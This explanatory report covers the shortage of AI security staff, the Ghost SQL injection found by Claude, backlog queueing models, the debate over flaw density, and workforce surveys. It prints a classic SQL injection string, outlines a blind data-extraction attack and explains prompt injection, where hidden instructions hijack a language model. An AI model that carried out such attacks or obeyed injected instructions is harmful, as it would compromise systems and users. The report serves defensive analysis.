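# The Shortage of AI Security Staff and the Growth of AI-Introduced Vulnerabilities

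## What AI security staff do, and how a vulnerability is found and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or an AI system that an attacker could use to do harm. Finding and removing these flaws was an established profession well before AI models could write code. AI now writes a growing share of software, runs inside products and searches code for flaws. Employers have therefore begun to look for AI security staff, people who can audit AI systems or supervise the AI tools that do security work.

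The questions that follow are how scarce these people are and whether vulnerabilities accumulate faster than staff can remove them. They are linked because AI both adds work and does some of it. Someone has to check the extra code and sort the extra reports of flaws, but a tool that confirms a flaw or drafts a repair saves hours of skilled labour. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a similar view, that language models can automate the search for flaws and even ease the skills gap, but can also help attackers automate their work.

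### One flaw, from commit to installation

In February 2026 an AI model found an SQL injection vulnerability in Ghost, an open-source program for running blogs and news sites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89*, a catalogue entry on this type of mistake, gives an example in which a program looks up a user's items by name. The program builds the SQL command by joining fixed text to whatever the user types. An attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command, and since "a" always equals "a", it returns everybody's items. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and supplies the typed values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command.

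Ghost's flaw was in a small function that sorts a site's tags in the order a visitor requests. The function inserted the visitor's text directly into the SQL. The flaw was introduced in version 3.24.0 and was still there in version 6. A flaw gets into a product when someone accepts a commit, a recorded change to the code. Coding agents can now write the change and other AI tools can review it, but a developer still decides whether to accept it, and may choose to do so without looking at it.

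Finding a vulnerability has become the easiest step. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other widely used open-source software, recommends prompting a model to rank the source files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then prompting it to find the worst vulnerability in each file as if it were playing in a hacking contest. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find the Ghost flaw. *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, Anthropic's published file on the case, includes the email in which Carlini told Ghost's developers which parts of the work Claude did. Claude found the flaw and wrote all of the attack code. Carlini confirmed the flaw by hand, ran the attack on a copy of Ghost on his own machine, wrote the email and tried to write a patch.

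The attack sends the database yes-or-no questions, such as whether the administrator's email address has more than ten characters. Ghost returns an ordinary list of tags if the answer is yes and an error if it is no. After 2,611 requests, none of which needed a login, the attack code had the administrator's email address, a scrambled form of the password, and a secret key that gives full control of the site. Carlini tested the attack on one kind of database. For MySQL, which he expected live sites to use, he wrote that a different signal "should probably work well", so even a careful human check relied partly on inference.

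Triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who should fix it. The Ghost flaw was easy to triage because the report came with a working attack, and the developers acknowledged it the same day. Many reports are harder. CNCF describes attack code that does not compile, and attack code aimed at the model's own imitation of the program, which suggests that the real program is safe. Other reports describe something the software was never meant to prevent, such as a privileged action by a user who already has full administrator rights. Each of these reports can take hours or days to evaluate. A model can help by comparing a report with the project's threat model (its written account of which attacks it defends against) or by trying to reproduce the attack. People have to decide what the threat model covers and deal with the consequences of the rating. Even the Ghost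 flaw received two different severity ratings on the standard ten-point scale, 9.1 in the report and 9.4 in the public record.

Anthropic (2026) calls human triage the "rate limiting step" in its wider search of open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside security firms it hires had reviewed 6,376 of them. Those firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainers, the people responsible for the project.

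The sender then reports the flaw, and has to decide how much to send and when to go public. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels AI-found flaws as such, attaches a candidate patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with any project due to receive many reports. Its deadline for publishing is 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, that falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, or to the day of the patch if that comes sooner. The policy also says that humans generally review findings before they are sent, but by the company's own count, 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unsorted findings.

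Ghost released its patch on 16 February, one day after the report. The patch replaces the pasted text with placeholders, which is the remedy given in MITRE's entry. It also adds tests, including one that checks that visitors can still sort tags. That test matters because whoever approves a patch has to judge both whether it stops the attack and whether it breaks anything. AI can draft the repair and the tests, and CNCF advises maintainers to let it, provided the developer who submits the code takes responsibility for it.

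The flaw also needed a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that numbers each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reserved CVE-2026-26980 on 17 February and published the record, the CVE Program's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026), on the 20th. Many of the organisations that may assign numbers are suppliers covering their own products, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the organisation closest to the product the first chance to assign one. The assigner must judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether two problems count as one, which depends mainly on whether developers could fix them independently, but software may fill in the description.

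Each record must also give the vulnerability's type or cause, normally from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a separate catalogue of types of mistake. For example, CVE-2026-26980 is a case of SQL injection, which is listed as CWE-89. The US standards institute NIST previously aimed to add details such as severity scores and product lists to every CVE record. Since April 2026, it has done so only for records that meet its priority criteria, because its staff could not keep up with submissions (NIST, 2026). Security teams use those details to decide what to patch first, so they now have to do more of that sorting themselves.

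The last step is installing the patch, which each site's operator has to do. Claude had needed very little human time to find the flaw in Ghost, but many operators still did not upgrade in time. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) reports that by 17 May, ninety days after the patch, attackers had planted malicious scripts on more than 700 sites, including pages at Harvard and Oxford. The scripts showed readers a fake "verify you are human" page that tricked them into installing malware. Nearly half the victims were personal blogs or independent sites, which seldom have anyone monitoring them, and XLab got no reply to most of its warnings. Besides upgrading, the owners of compromised sites had to replace every stolen key and clean the articles in the database.

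### The two jobs

An auditor of AI systems looks for ways a system could go wrong before an attacker finds them. The audit begins with a threat model, as any security review does. *Practical AI Security*, a handbook from No Starch Press, has a chapter on drawing one up for AI. The auditor then examines areas that ordinary reviews do not cover.

| What the auditor examines | A typical question | Knowledge it takes |
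|---|---|---|
| Permissions | If the agent goes wrong, what can it read, change or delete? | Access control, cloud systems |
| Data | Can private records leak out, or can an outsider plant text that the model will read? | Data protection, how models train on and retrieve data |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Does a command hidden in an email change what the system does? | Attacks on language models |
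| Behaviour under test | How often does it fail over many runs, and would it act the same way outside the test? | Experimental design, statistics |

The third row covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Like SQL injection, it turns data into commands, but it has no fix as clean as the parameterised query, because a language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text.

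Permissions limit the damage when that happens, but many organisations have not set them. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026), drawing on more than 1,200 organisations, found that over half of those building with AI had given agent software access to their cloud systems without guardrails. Orca sells cloud security, so it has a reason to look for and publish such gaps.

Supervising AI security tools is closer to traditional security work. The supervisor checks the tools' findings, approves their patches and stops the tools when they are about to do something wrong. The supervisor must be able to reproduce an attack, know the software under repair well, and recognize the tool's typical errors, such as the attack on an imitation program. In the Ghost case, Corgea's *Ghost has a SQL injection in Content API*, a copy of Ghost's advisory, gives site owners who cannot upgrade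 a temporary rule that blocks any request of the suspicious form, but warns that the rule may also block legitimate requests. An AI tool with the authority to apply rules like this could break a working site while defending it, and somebody has to notice and undo the damage.

Few people have both security and machine-learning skills, partly because the two are separate careers. Security engineers learn how code, networks and operating systems fail, while machine-learning engineers learn statistics and model training, usually without anyone trying to break their work. The two fields also have conflicting habits. On Carlini's test site, the same request produced the same error every time, so one run was enough for a test. A language model may follow a hidden instruction in three runs out of a hundred, and the auditor has to decide whether that counts as a vulnerability and how many runs would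 show that a repair had worked. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) describes this variability as disorienting for teams used to deterministic systems (Lakera, too, sells protection against the problem). The field is also young. Sivesind (2024) reported that about a third of technology professionals in a 2024 survey by the publisher O'Reilly said AI security skills were in short supply, with prompt injection already a particular gap.

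The supervising job probably requires less knowledge of machine learning than the auditing job. An experienced security engineer can check an SQL injection found by a model without knowing how the model works.

### Introduced, discovered and deployed

News reports often don't distinguish flaws that AI caused from flaws that AI found. AI found the Ghost flaw, but a person almost certainly wrote the code, which goes back to Ghost 3, before coding agents existed. A rise in such discoveries is evidence about how well AI can search for flaws, not about whether it writes bad code.

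An AI-introduced vulnerability is one that enters a product through AI, for example in code that an AI wrote. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published flaws back to the tools that produced the code. One flaw it lists, CVE-2026-33890, allowed a stranger to register a passkey, a substitute for a password, in a program called MyTube and gain administrator rights. The Radar attributes the faulty code to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Radar's operators warn that its results may contain errors, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* presents the project as the first of its kind, so there is little to check it against.

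AI can also introduce a vulnerability when someone builds an AI component into the product. These flaws count as AI-deployed, whoever wrote the code. For example, an agent may have permission to delete a company's cloud storage when its task is only to read from it. AnythingLLM, an application that connects language models to users' own databases, had an older kind of flaw, SQL injection. HackerNoon's *A 56000 Star AI App Shipped With a Textbook SQL Injection Flaw* (2026), written by the person who found it, describes how three of the application's database connectors pasted a table name into an SQL command, the same mistake as Ghost's.

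One flaw can belong to more than one group. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people operate through chat applications. One of its flaws, CVE-2026-32021, let in anyone whose display name matched an identity on the approved list, even though users can change their display names at will. The Radar also traces that code to Claude Code, so the flaw was both written by an AI and located in an AI agent. The groups still need separate names because they call for different responses: better review of AI-written code, more people to handle reports, or tighter control over what agents may do.

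### Why CVE records are a poor count

The number of CVE records is an unreliable measure of how many flaws software has. A flaw gets a record only if somebody finds it, somebody discloses it and an assigner accepts it, so more searching produces more records even if software is getting no worse. Many real flaws never get a record. Across its whole search, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records, against 5,087 reported flaws. Some of the reports may be wrong and others are still confidential, but Anthropic also lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some release the fix without one.

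The rules exclude other flaws on purpose. The CVE Program tells assigners not to number flaws in software that was never publicly available, which leaves out every program a company writes for its own use, with or without AI. They also shouldn't normally number a well-understood setting that an authorised user changed. The agent with too many permissions will usually fall under that rule, so one of the most common AI-deployed flaws rarely appears in the catalogue. If fifty products share the same faulty code, the flaw gets only one record. But an assigner who cannot decide should err towards issuing a number, so some records describe problems that may not be vulnerabilities.

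CVE records also don't reliably show AI's part in a flaw. Ghost thanked Carlini and Claude in its advisory, but the CVE record lists how the flaw was discovered as "unknown".

The number of records is an even poorer measure of harm. When GitHub published the Ghost record on 20 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, but that there was no known exploitation. Three months later, attackers had used the flaw to compromise more than 700 sites, yet it still counts as one record in the catalogue, the same as a flaw that nobody ever used.

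## The arithmetic of a growing backlog

Whether vulnerabilities pile up depends on how fast people find them and how fast people fix them. Most arguments about AI and security staff assume some relation between these two rates without writing it down. It is short:

*backlog next month = backlog this month + new findings − fixes*

The backlog is the number of known vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. Findings and fixes depend in turn on other quantities:

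*new findings = volume of code × flaws per unit of code × share of flaws detected*

*repair capacity = staff hours ÷ hours per fix*

A team fixes as many flaws as its capacity allows, or fewer if it runs out of work. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses nearly the same balance for each system in a company's network, but adds a factor for the share of findings that are real and worth acting on. The backlog counts only known flaws, so a company can shrink it by searching less, without becoming any safer.

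### A worked example

Suppose a company writes 200,000 lines of code a month with one flaw in every 2,000 lines, and its tools catch 80% of the flaws. That gives 80 findings a month. Five engineers each have 100 hours a month for repairs and need five hours for an average fix, so together they can make 100 fixes a month. (These numbers are invented, and real rates vary enormously.)

The team has capacity to spare, but flaws still wait because findings arrive irregularly and some fixes take longer than others. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which findings arrive at random, repair times vary at random around their average, and a single repairer takes the findings in order. The mean time from finding to fix, in months, is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

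| Findings a month | Mean time from finding to fix | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 96 | 7.5 days | 24 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 120 | No stable average | Grows by 20 a month |

Going from 80 findings to 96 adds 20% more work but makes the delay five times longer. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models patching as this kind of queue and notes that the queue grows without bound once arrivals reach capacity. This happens even when arrivals only equal capacity, because the team can't save idle time for busier weeks.

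Suppose that coding agents double the volume of code and nothing else changes. Findings rise to 160 a month. To keep up, the company needs more than eight engineers, fixes that take less than 3.125 hours each, or a drop of more than 37.5% in flaws per line. It could also combine four-hour fixes with a 25% drop in flaws per line, which would leave 120 findings a month and the capacity to fix 125.

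The simple queue underestimates how long flaws stay open. It treats five engineers as one very fast engineer, and if each of them works on a separate flaw, the 1.5 days becomes about 2.3. Real repair times also vary much more than the model assumes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) fits patching records and finds a heavy tail, meaning that a few repairs take vastly longer than the typical one. This variation alone causes delay, because everything behind a slow repair has to wait. In the M/M/1 queue, the standard deviation of repair times equals the mean. If it were three times the mean, the team with 80 findings a month, with the same staff and average repair time, would take 6.3 days per flaw instead of 1.5, including the wait. Heavy tails also make a large backlog last longer.

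Software projects often run at or beyond capacity. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) examined 2,000 issues from the Apache open-source projects and 2,000 from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all the Mozilla ones joined queues where work was arriving at least as fast as people completed it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in queues that were shrinking. The samples come from general issue trackers, so they are only indirect evidence about how projects handle security flaws. The overload didn't stop the projects, which carried on while many issues in both trackers sat untouched for a year or more.

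### The slowest stage sets the pace

Repair is only one stage in removing a flaw. Suppose the same company can triage 150 flaws a month, repair 100, release 120 fixes and install 60. With 80 findings a month, it removes 60 flaws, and 20 fixes are left waiting for installation. If a better search tool doubles the findings to 160, each month 10 flaws get stuck at triage, 50 at repair and 40 at installation. The backlog then grows by 100 a month instead of 20, and the company still removes only 60 flaws. Hiring more repair engineers would only move part of the backlog to later stages.

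Security Boulevard's *112 or 22 to 2* (2026) discusses an early AI search of Firefox that produced 112 possible bugs, 22 confirmed vulnerabilities and two that the model could exploit. The article expects the bottleneck to move from discovery to validation, and then to prioritisation and repair as validation becomes more automated. If only one report in five is a confirmed vulnerability, triage staff have to handle five times as many items as repair staff.

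According to WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, a team at Arizona State University found around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models, around 600 after giving the models better workflows, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known flaws. By then the team could not report the flaws as fast as it found them, because a proper report included detailed research and a proposed fix.

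Overload can also make triage worse, so that serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. In Faghani's model, triage quality starts to fall once actionable findings exceed triage capacity. The rate of decline is an assumption that a company would have to calibrate from its own records.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* divides a flaw's life into the time before discovery, in the queue and under repair. Faster discovery shortens the first period and, with fixed staff, lengthens the second. This can still be worthwhile if a flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden for ten years, but less so if attackers learn about it while it waits. The code of an open-source fix is often public before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such Firefox fixes into working one-click attacks for six releases, at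 roughly $1,000 each. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September 2026, which shortens the wait for the update. Faster releases help much less with software that each operator has to update by hand, like Ghost, because the delay is at installation.

### Do flaws grow exponentially and staff linearly?

A common worry is that vulnerabilities grow exponentially while the number of people who can fix them grows linearly. WeLiveSecurity, for example, describes the growth in discoveries as exponential and says it could be a breaking point for patching teams.

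If both halves of the claim were true and stayed true, the team would eventually be unable to clear the backlog. Suppose findings start at 80 a month and grow by half every year, while the company hires two engineers a year. After one year, the team gets 120 findings a month and can fix 140. After two years, it gets 180 and can fix 180. After three, it gets 270 and can fix 220, and the gap keeps widening.

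But findings have to keep growing, and better search cannot sustain that alone, because nobody can detect more than 100% of the flaws. Past that point, findings can only grow if the volume of code grows faster than flaws per line fall. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Firefox had between 17 and 31 security fixes a month throughout 2025, then 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Most of April's jump came from one search of existing code. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that the April release fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One of the bugs Mozilla described from this work was 20 years old. A search like that causes a spike, so we can't infer much about later growth from the monthly numbers, even though they look exponential at first sight.

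Changes in counting can also exaggerate growth. Mozilla used to group memory-safety flaws found by its own staff under one CVE number, but now publishes an advisory for each, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). WeLiveSecurity counted 571 CVE records in Microsoft's monthly patches for June 2026, but only 208 were Microsoft's own.

The claim also treats hiring as the only source of capacity. The Firefox figures count fixes, so they show repairs increasing more than fivefold between March and April, far faster than any company could hire. Mozilla advised other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else". By November, the Firefox team was putting 27% of its engineering effort into security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Older evidence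 shows the same flexibility. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla and at Apache Tomcat, a web server, changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

Moving people to fix flaws has limits. Their other work stops, and once everybody is fixing flaws, the company has nobody left to move. The people who move also need to know the code. Stucke modelled what would happen in five organisations if teams could borrow spare capacity from other teams whose staff had worked on the same projects. The share of critical work that teams could handle rose by 85 percentage points in one organisation and not at all in another.

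Automated repair would undermine the claim even more. If the time per fix fell by a third each year, the original five engineers could make 150 fixes a month after one year, 225 after two and about 338 after three. They would keep up with the 50% annual growth in findings without any new hires. It is uncertain whether AI can speed up repair this much. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) is less confident that AI can patch vulnerabilities than that it can find them, because a patch often requires broader testing and understanding of the system.

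Safer code adds fewer flaws to the backlog. If code volume grows by half every year and flaws per line fall by a third, the number of new flaws stays flat. Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects that developers will eventually run AI searches for vulnerabilities before release, so that new code ships largely free of them. Deleting code also removes its flaws without any repair. Schneier imagines software that an AI writes for one task and the user then throws away, though he also expects lots of it to stay on networks for a long time.

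Prioritisation does not shorten the backlog, but it makes it less dangerous. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites evidence that fewer than 6% of published CVE records are ever exploited. Six per cent of 160 findings a month is about ten, which the five engineers could easily handle if they knew which ten. They don't know, but sorting by severity helps. When Stucke replayed the history of the two issue trackers with the same capacity but the most severe items first, critical items spent 227 fewer days in Apache's queue and 59 fewer in Mozilla's. In the real Apache data, an issue's priority label predicted how quickly people resolved it about as well as chance, so assigning priorities does not help unless engineers follow them.

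AI may make prioritisation harder. Chauvin notes that in 2025 CISA added around 240 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, while about 4,000 received a critical rating. He thinks the gap exists mostly because attackers lack the time to exploit every flaw, and AI that writes attacks would give them that time. This had not visibly happened by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck found AI-discovered flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026.

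So the exponential claim depends on too many things staying constant to be a general law. But a team can fall behind for years without exponential growth. In the example, the team falls behind because it steadily receives 120 findings but can handle only 100.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

How long a surge of findings can last depends on how many flaws there are. Schneier wrote in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) that each repair noticeably reduces the danger if flaws are sparse. If they are plentiful (usually called "dense"), defenders and attackers will mostly find different ones, so fixing one more barely helps.

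Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had already argued that the data could not rule out the dense case. He took flaws from a public database, dated each one to the release of the earliest affected version, and checked whether people found fewer as a program aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. If there is no decline, the supply of flaws is effectively infinite and an attacker is very unlikely to rediscover any particular one. In that case, publishing a flaw causes attacks that would never otherwise have happened. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching them and recovering from them. Even the reading of his data most favourable to flaw-hunters gave a half-life of 2.5 to 3.5 years (he gives both figures).

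Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single operating system, OpenBSD. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through its source history to see when each one entered the code. They found that 87 were already there when the study began. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Ozment and Schechter estimated from a fitted model that people had found about two-thirds of the original stock. In an earlier reply, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment had predicted a faster decline than the larger data set showed.

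The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Half of the old flaws reported in OpenBSD took at least 2.6 years to find, about as long as in Rescorla's best case. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports might partly reflect a loss of interest. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers care more than most about security, and an ordinary program may well be worse.

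Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. On this view, fixing the easy-to-find flaws is worthwhile even if thousands of harder ones remain, and removing a whole class of mistakes is better still.

AI has revived the argument over how common flaws are in software, but hasn't settled it. After its 271 fixes, Mozilla declared that "the defects are finite". In *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, Aggarwal and Singh (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. They argued that flaws had always been dense and people had lacked the tools to see it. Both work for HackerOne, which sells help with checking and managing reported flaws. Their method estimates the number of flaws in a program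 from two searches of equal effort, with the flaws found in the first removed before the second, much as biologists count frogs in a pond. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, the original number was about n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂). Finding 80 flaws and then 60 implies a total of about 320, while finding 800 and then 720 implies about 8,000.

Both pairs of numbers are hypothetical, and even in the second the number of flaws is finite. If each round of searching found a tenth of the remaining flaws, fewer than 800 of the 8,000 would be left after 22 rounds. That would be impractical if each round took a team of experts a year, but the early AI search of Firefox covered roughly 6,000 files in two weeks. Whether flaws are "dense" therefore depends partly on how much effort searching takes, and as searching gets easier, repair becomes the main difficulty. At 100 fixes a month, repairing the roughly 7,200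 flaws found would take six years.

The best evidence would come from repeated searches of the same program, but there is little of it so far. Months after the April fixes, another model found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), so the first search had clearly not found them all. The drop from 271 to 81 is consistent with depletion, but the model, the effort and the code had all changed, so the frog formula doesn't apply. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed.

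Attempts to settle the matter by proof help less. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos wrote a program that can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. It starts with 11, and each run adds a new module with five more. To the objection that the program creates its own flaws, they reply that a flaw's origin doesn't matter for a proof that infinitely many can exist. That's true, but the origin matters a lot to somebody with a backlog. The program has a finite number of vulnerabilities at any moment, and the number grows without limit because the program keeps writing bad code.

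### Old stock and new flow

Code that nobody changes contains a fixed number of flaws, so searching and fixing can eventually remove them. New code keeps adding flaws for as long as people and AI systems write it. Faghani's model includes both sources. In the model, once a search has worked through the flaws in the old code, the rate of findings settles at the rate at which new flaws enter, less any that disappear when someone deletes or rewrites the code. A better search tool changes how soon that happens and how many flaws remain hidden, but it doesn't change the final rate.

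Suppose a company has 2,400 undiscovered flaws in its existing code. New code adds 48 a month, and its tools find 2% of the hidden flaws each month, which is also 48. Its engineers can fix 100 a month, so no backlog builds up. A new model then raises the detection rate to 10% a month, and the tools find 240 flaws in the first month. The backlog of known, unfixed flaws grows for 13 months, reaches about 750, and takes until the 37th month to clear. By one measure, the software gets safer throughout this period. The total number of flaws, known and unknown, falls from the first month because new code adds 48 a month while engineers fix 100.

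The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on how many new flaws arrive each month. If coding agents double the new flaws to 96 a month, the engineers can still keep up, but they have only four fixes a month left for the backlog, which takes 30 years to clear. With 120 new flaws a month, they never clear it.

WeLiveSecurity hopes for the first outcome, a peak in discoveries followed by calm, as AI reaches the end of the old software and developers check new code before releasing it. The historical record supports the hope about old software better than the hope about new code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure with time, but the newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The data end in 2020, before coding agents. Mozilla,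 which declared that defects are finite, adds in a footnote that if AI makes programs too complex for people to understand, bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

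## What surveys and job statistics say about the shortage of AI security staff

How fast a company can triage and repair flaws depends partly on whether it can get qualified people. Most published claims about a shortage of such people come from surveys in which security professionals describe their own teams. Data on job advertisements, pay and layoffs suggest a narrower shortage than the surveys do. Experienced specialists are hard to find, but security workers in general are not obviously scarce.

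### What security teams report

The largest survey comes from ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) draws on answers from 16,029 practitioners and managers in mid-2025. When asked which skills their teams needed, 41% of respondents named AI, the most common answer, and 36% named cloud security. Compared with a year earlier, the share reporting a critical or significant skills need rose from 44% to 59%, and the share who thought they had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%. The next edition is due on 9 December 2026 (ISC2, 2026).

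The sample is large enough to have almost no random error, but the 41% doesn't measure how many teams lack somebody who can audit an AI system, because "AI" covers very different skills. ISC2 also asked which AI skills the profession should develop, and the most popular answer, at 42%, was using AI to detect and respond to threats, while 35% chose defending AI models from attack. Only the second is close to an auditor's job. Just 22% of respondents were learning to audit AI systems, less than half the share building general AI knowledge, and this is a better clue to the shortage of auditors.

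The SANS Institute, which sells security training, and its certification arm GIAC surveyed 947 security leaders and human-resources staff, more than half of them in North America. Respondents had to choose whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" was the bigger problem. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% chose the first. The full report by SANS (2026) says 52% did so the year before.

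Making respondents choose between a staff shortage and a skills gap hides the teams that have both. The two are also hard to separate, because a team with too few people may have little time to learn new skills and then report a skills gap. In the same survey, 60% said lack of time due to workload was their greatest barrier to training.

SANS also found that 27% of organisations blamed a breach directly on gaps in their staff's abilities. I would put little weight on this figure as evidence, though it is the most alarming in any of these surveys, because somebody looking back on a breach can nearly always name a skill that would have prevented it. A convincing test would compare breach rates at well-trained and poorly trained teams of similar size.

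In O'Reilly's 2024 survey, about a third of technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills. The publisher returned to the subject in September 2026 with a survey of 209 security professionals. Loukides (2026) presents the results in *The State of AI Security* and argues that defenders already benefit from AI tools but will need new policies and budgets. Markovic (2026) reports in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* that 49% of respondents worried about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output. Only about a quarter relied on AI to detect threats or respond to incidents, so many teams may have few AI security tools to supervise yet.

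11% of respondents worried about prompt injection, which O'Reilly had singled out as a skills gap two years earlier. Loukides thinks the number is too low. The low figure could mean that most teams have the problem under control or that they don't understand it, and a survey of worries can't show which.

The security vendor Barracuda surveyed IT and security staff at organisations with 100 to 2,000 employees. According to *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap* (Mushegian, 2026), 94% reported skills gaps and 68% reported gaps linked to AI risks. ISC2 similarly found that 95% of teams had at least one skills need. Because nearly everyone reports a gap, these overall figures can't be used to tell a team in serious trouble from an ordinary one. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects and also sells training, found a lower figure for AI security, with 57% of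 organisations reporting a capability gap. Its survey covered 400 IT professionals and managers responsible for hiring and training, according to *Security concerns top barrier to AI adoption, report says* (Lagonsin, 2026).

All these sponsors sell something that an employer worried about the shortage might buy. SANS and O'Reilly sell training, Barracuda sells security products, and ISC2 (2026) announced in July that it was developing an AI security certification. The answers may still be accurate, but these interests can affect which questions the sponsors ask and which results they put in the headline. Among respondents, a manager who wants a bigger training budget has a reason to report a gap, while a team that knows little about AI may not realise what it is missing. The surveys also record opinions about ability, which are weaker evidence than watching people try to audit a system.

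### The missing 4.8 million

ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) gives the best-known estimate in this debate, that the world lacked 4.8 million cybersecurity workers in 2024. It estimates that 5.5 million were employed and 10.2 million were needed (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). These figures cover all security work, not just work involving AI.

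The methodology published by ISC2 (2024) amounts to a subtraction:

*gap = (jobs employers would like to have − current workers) − people entering the field*

Suppose a company has ten security staff, its security manager would like fifteen, and one newcomer to the field is likely to be available for it to hire. The company adds four people to the gap, even if its finance department has approved no new posts and it is advertising none.

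ISC2 combined surveys, trends and outside data to estimate the gap for the United States, then used that estimate as the baseline for the rest of the world, so any error in the American figure also affects the global one. ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce estimate because it lacked reliable data on how many people worked there. The popular comparison of 4.8 million missing workers with 5.5 million employed therefore covers two different sets of countries and overstates the shortage relative to the workforce.

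The estimated shortage grew by 19% in a year when the workforce grew by 0.1%. Nearly all of the increase came from a rise in the number of workers needed, from 9.5 million to 10.2 million, according to Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. In the same ISC2 study, 37% of respondents reported budget cuts and a quarter reported layoffs. The estimate rose because security teams wanted more colleagues, even though their employers were cutting back.

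CYE's *Has the Cybersecurity Workforce Peaked?* (2024) describes an open letter to ISC2 in which Ira Winkler, a security executive at CYE, argued that the workforce gap did not measure true demand. Winkler wrote the letter after talking with dozens of unemployed security professionals. A security manager at a large e-commerce company told Assured (2024) that both sides were right. The company came up short of staff every time it measured its needs, but it had "no funding" for more and no open positions. A critic in the same article saw the research as self-serving because it implies that more people should get ISC2's certificates.

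Other estimates have the same problem or a worse one. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures reported 3.5 million unfilled jobs worldwide in 2023. In *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, Schneier wrote that these numbers never made sense to him, and quoted the security manager Ben Rothke, who saw no shortage of generalists or middle managers. *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* (Ross, 2025) lists four published estimates between 2.8 and 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the real number.

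ISC2 dropped the estimate in 2025, saying that respondents had come to see missing skills as a more important problem than missing people. This reason differs from the critics' objection to the formula, which would apply in any year.

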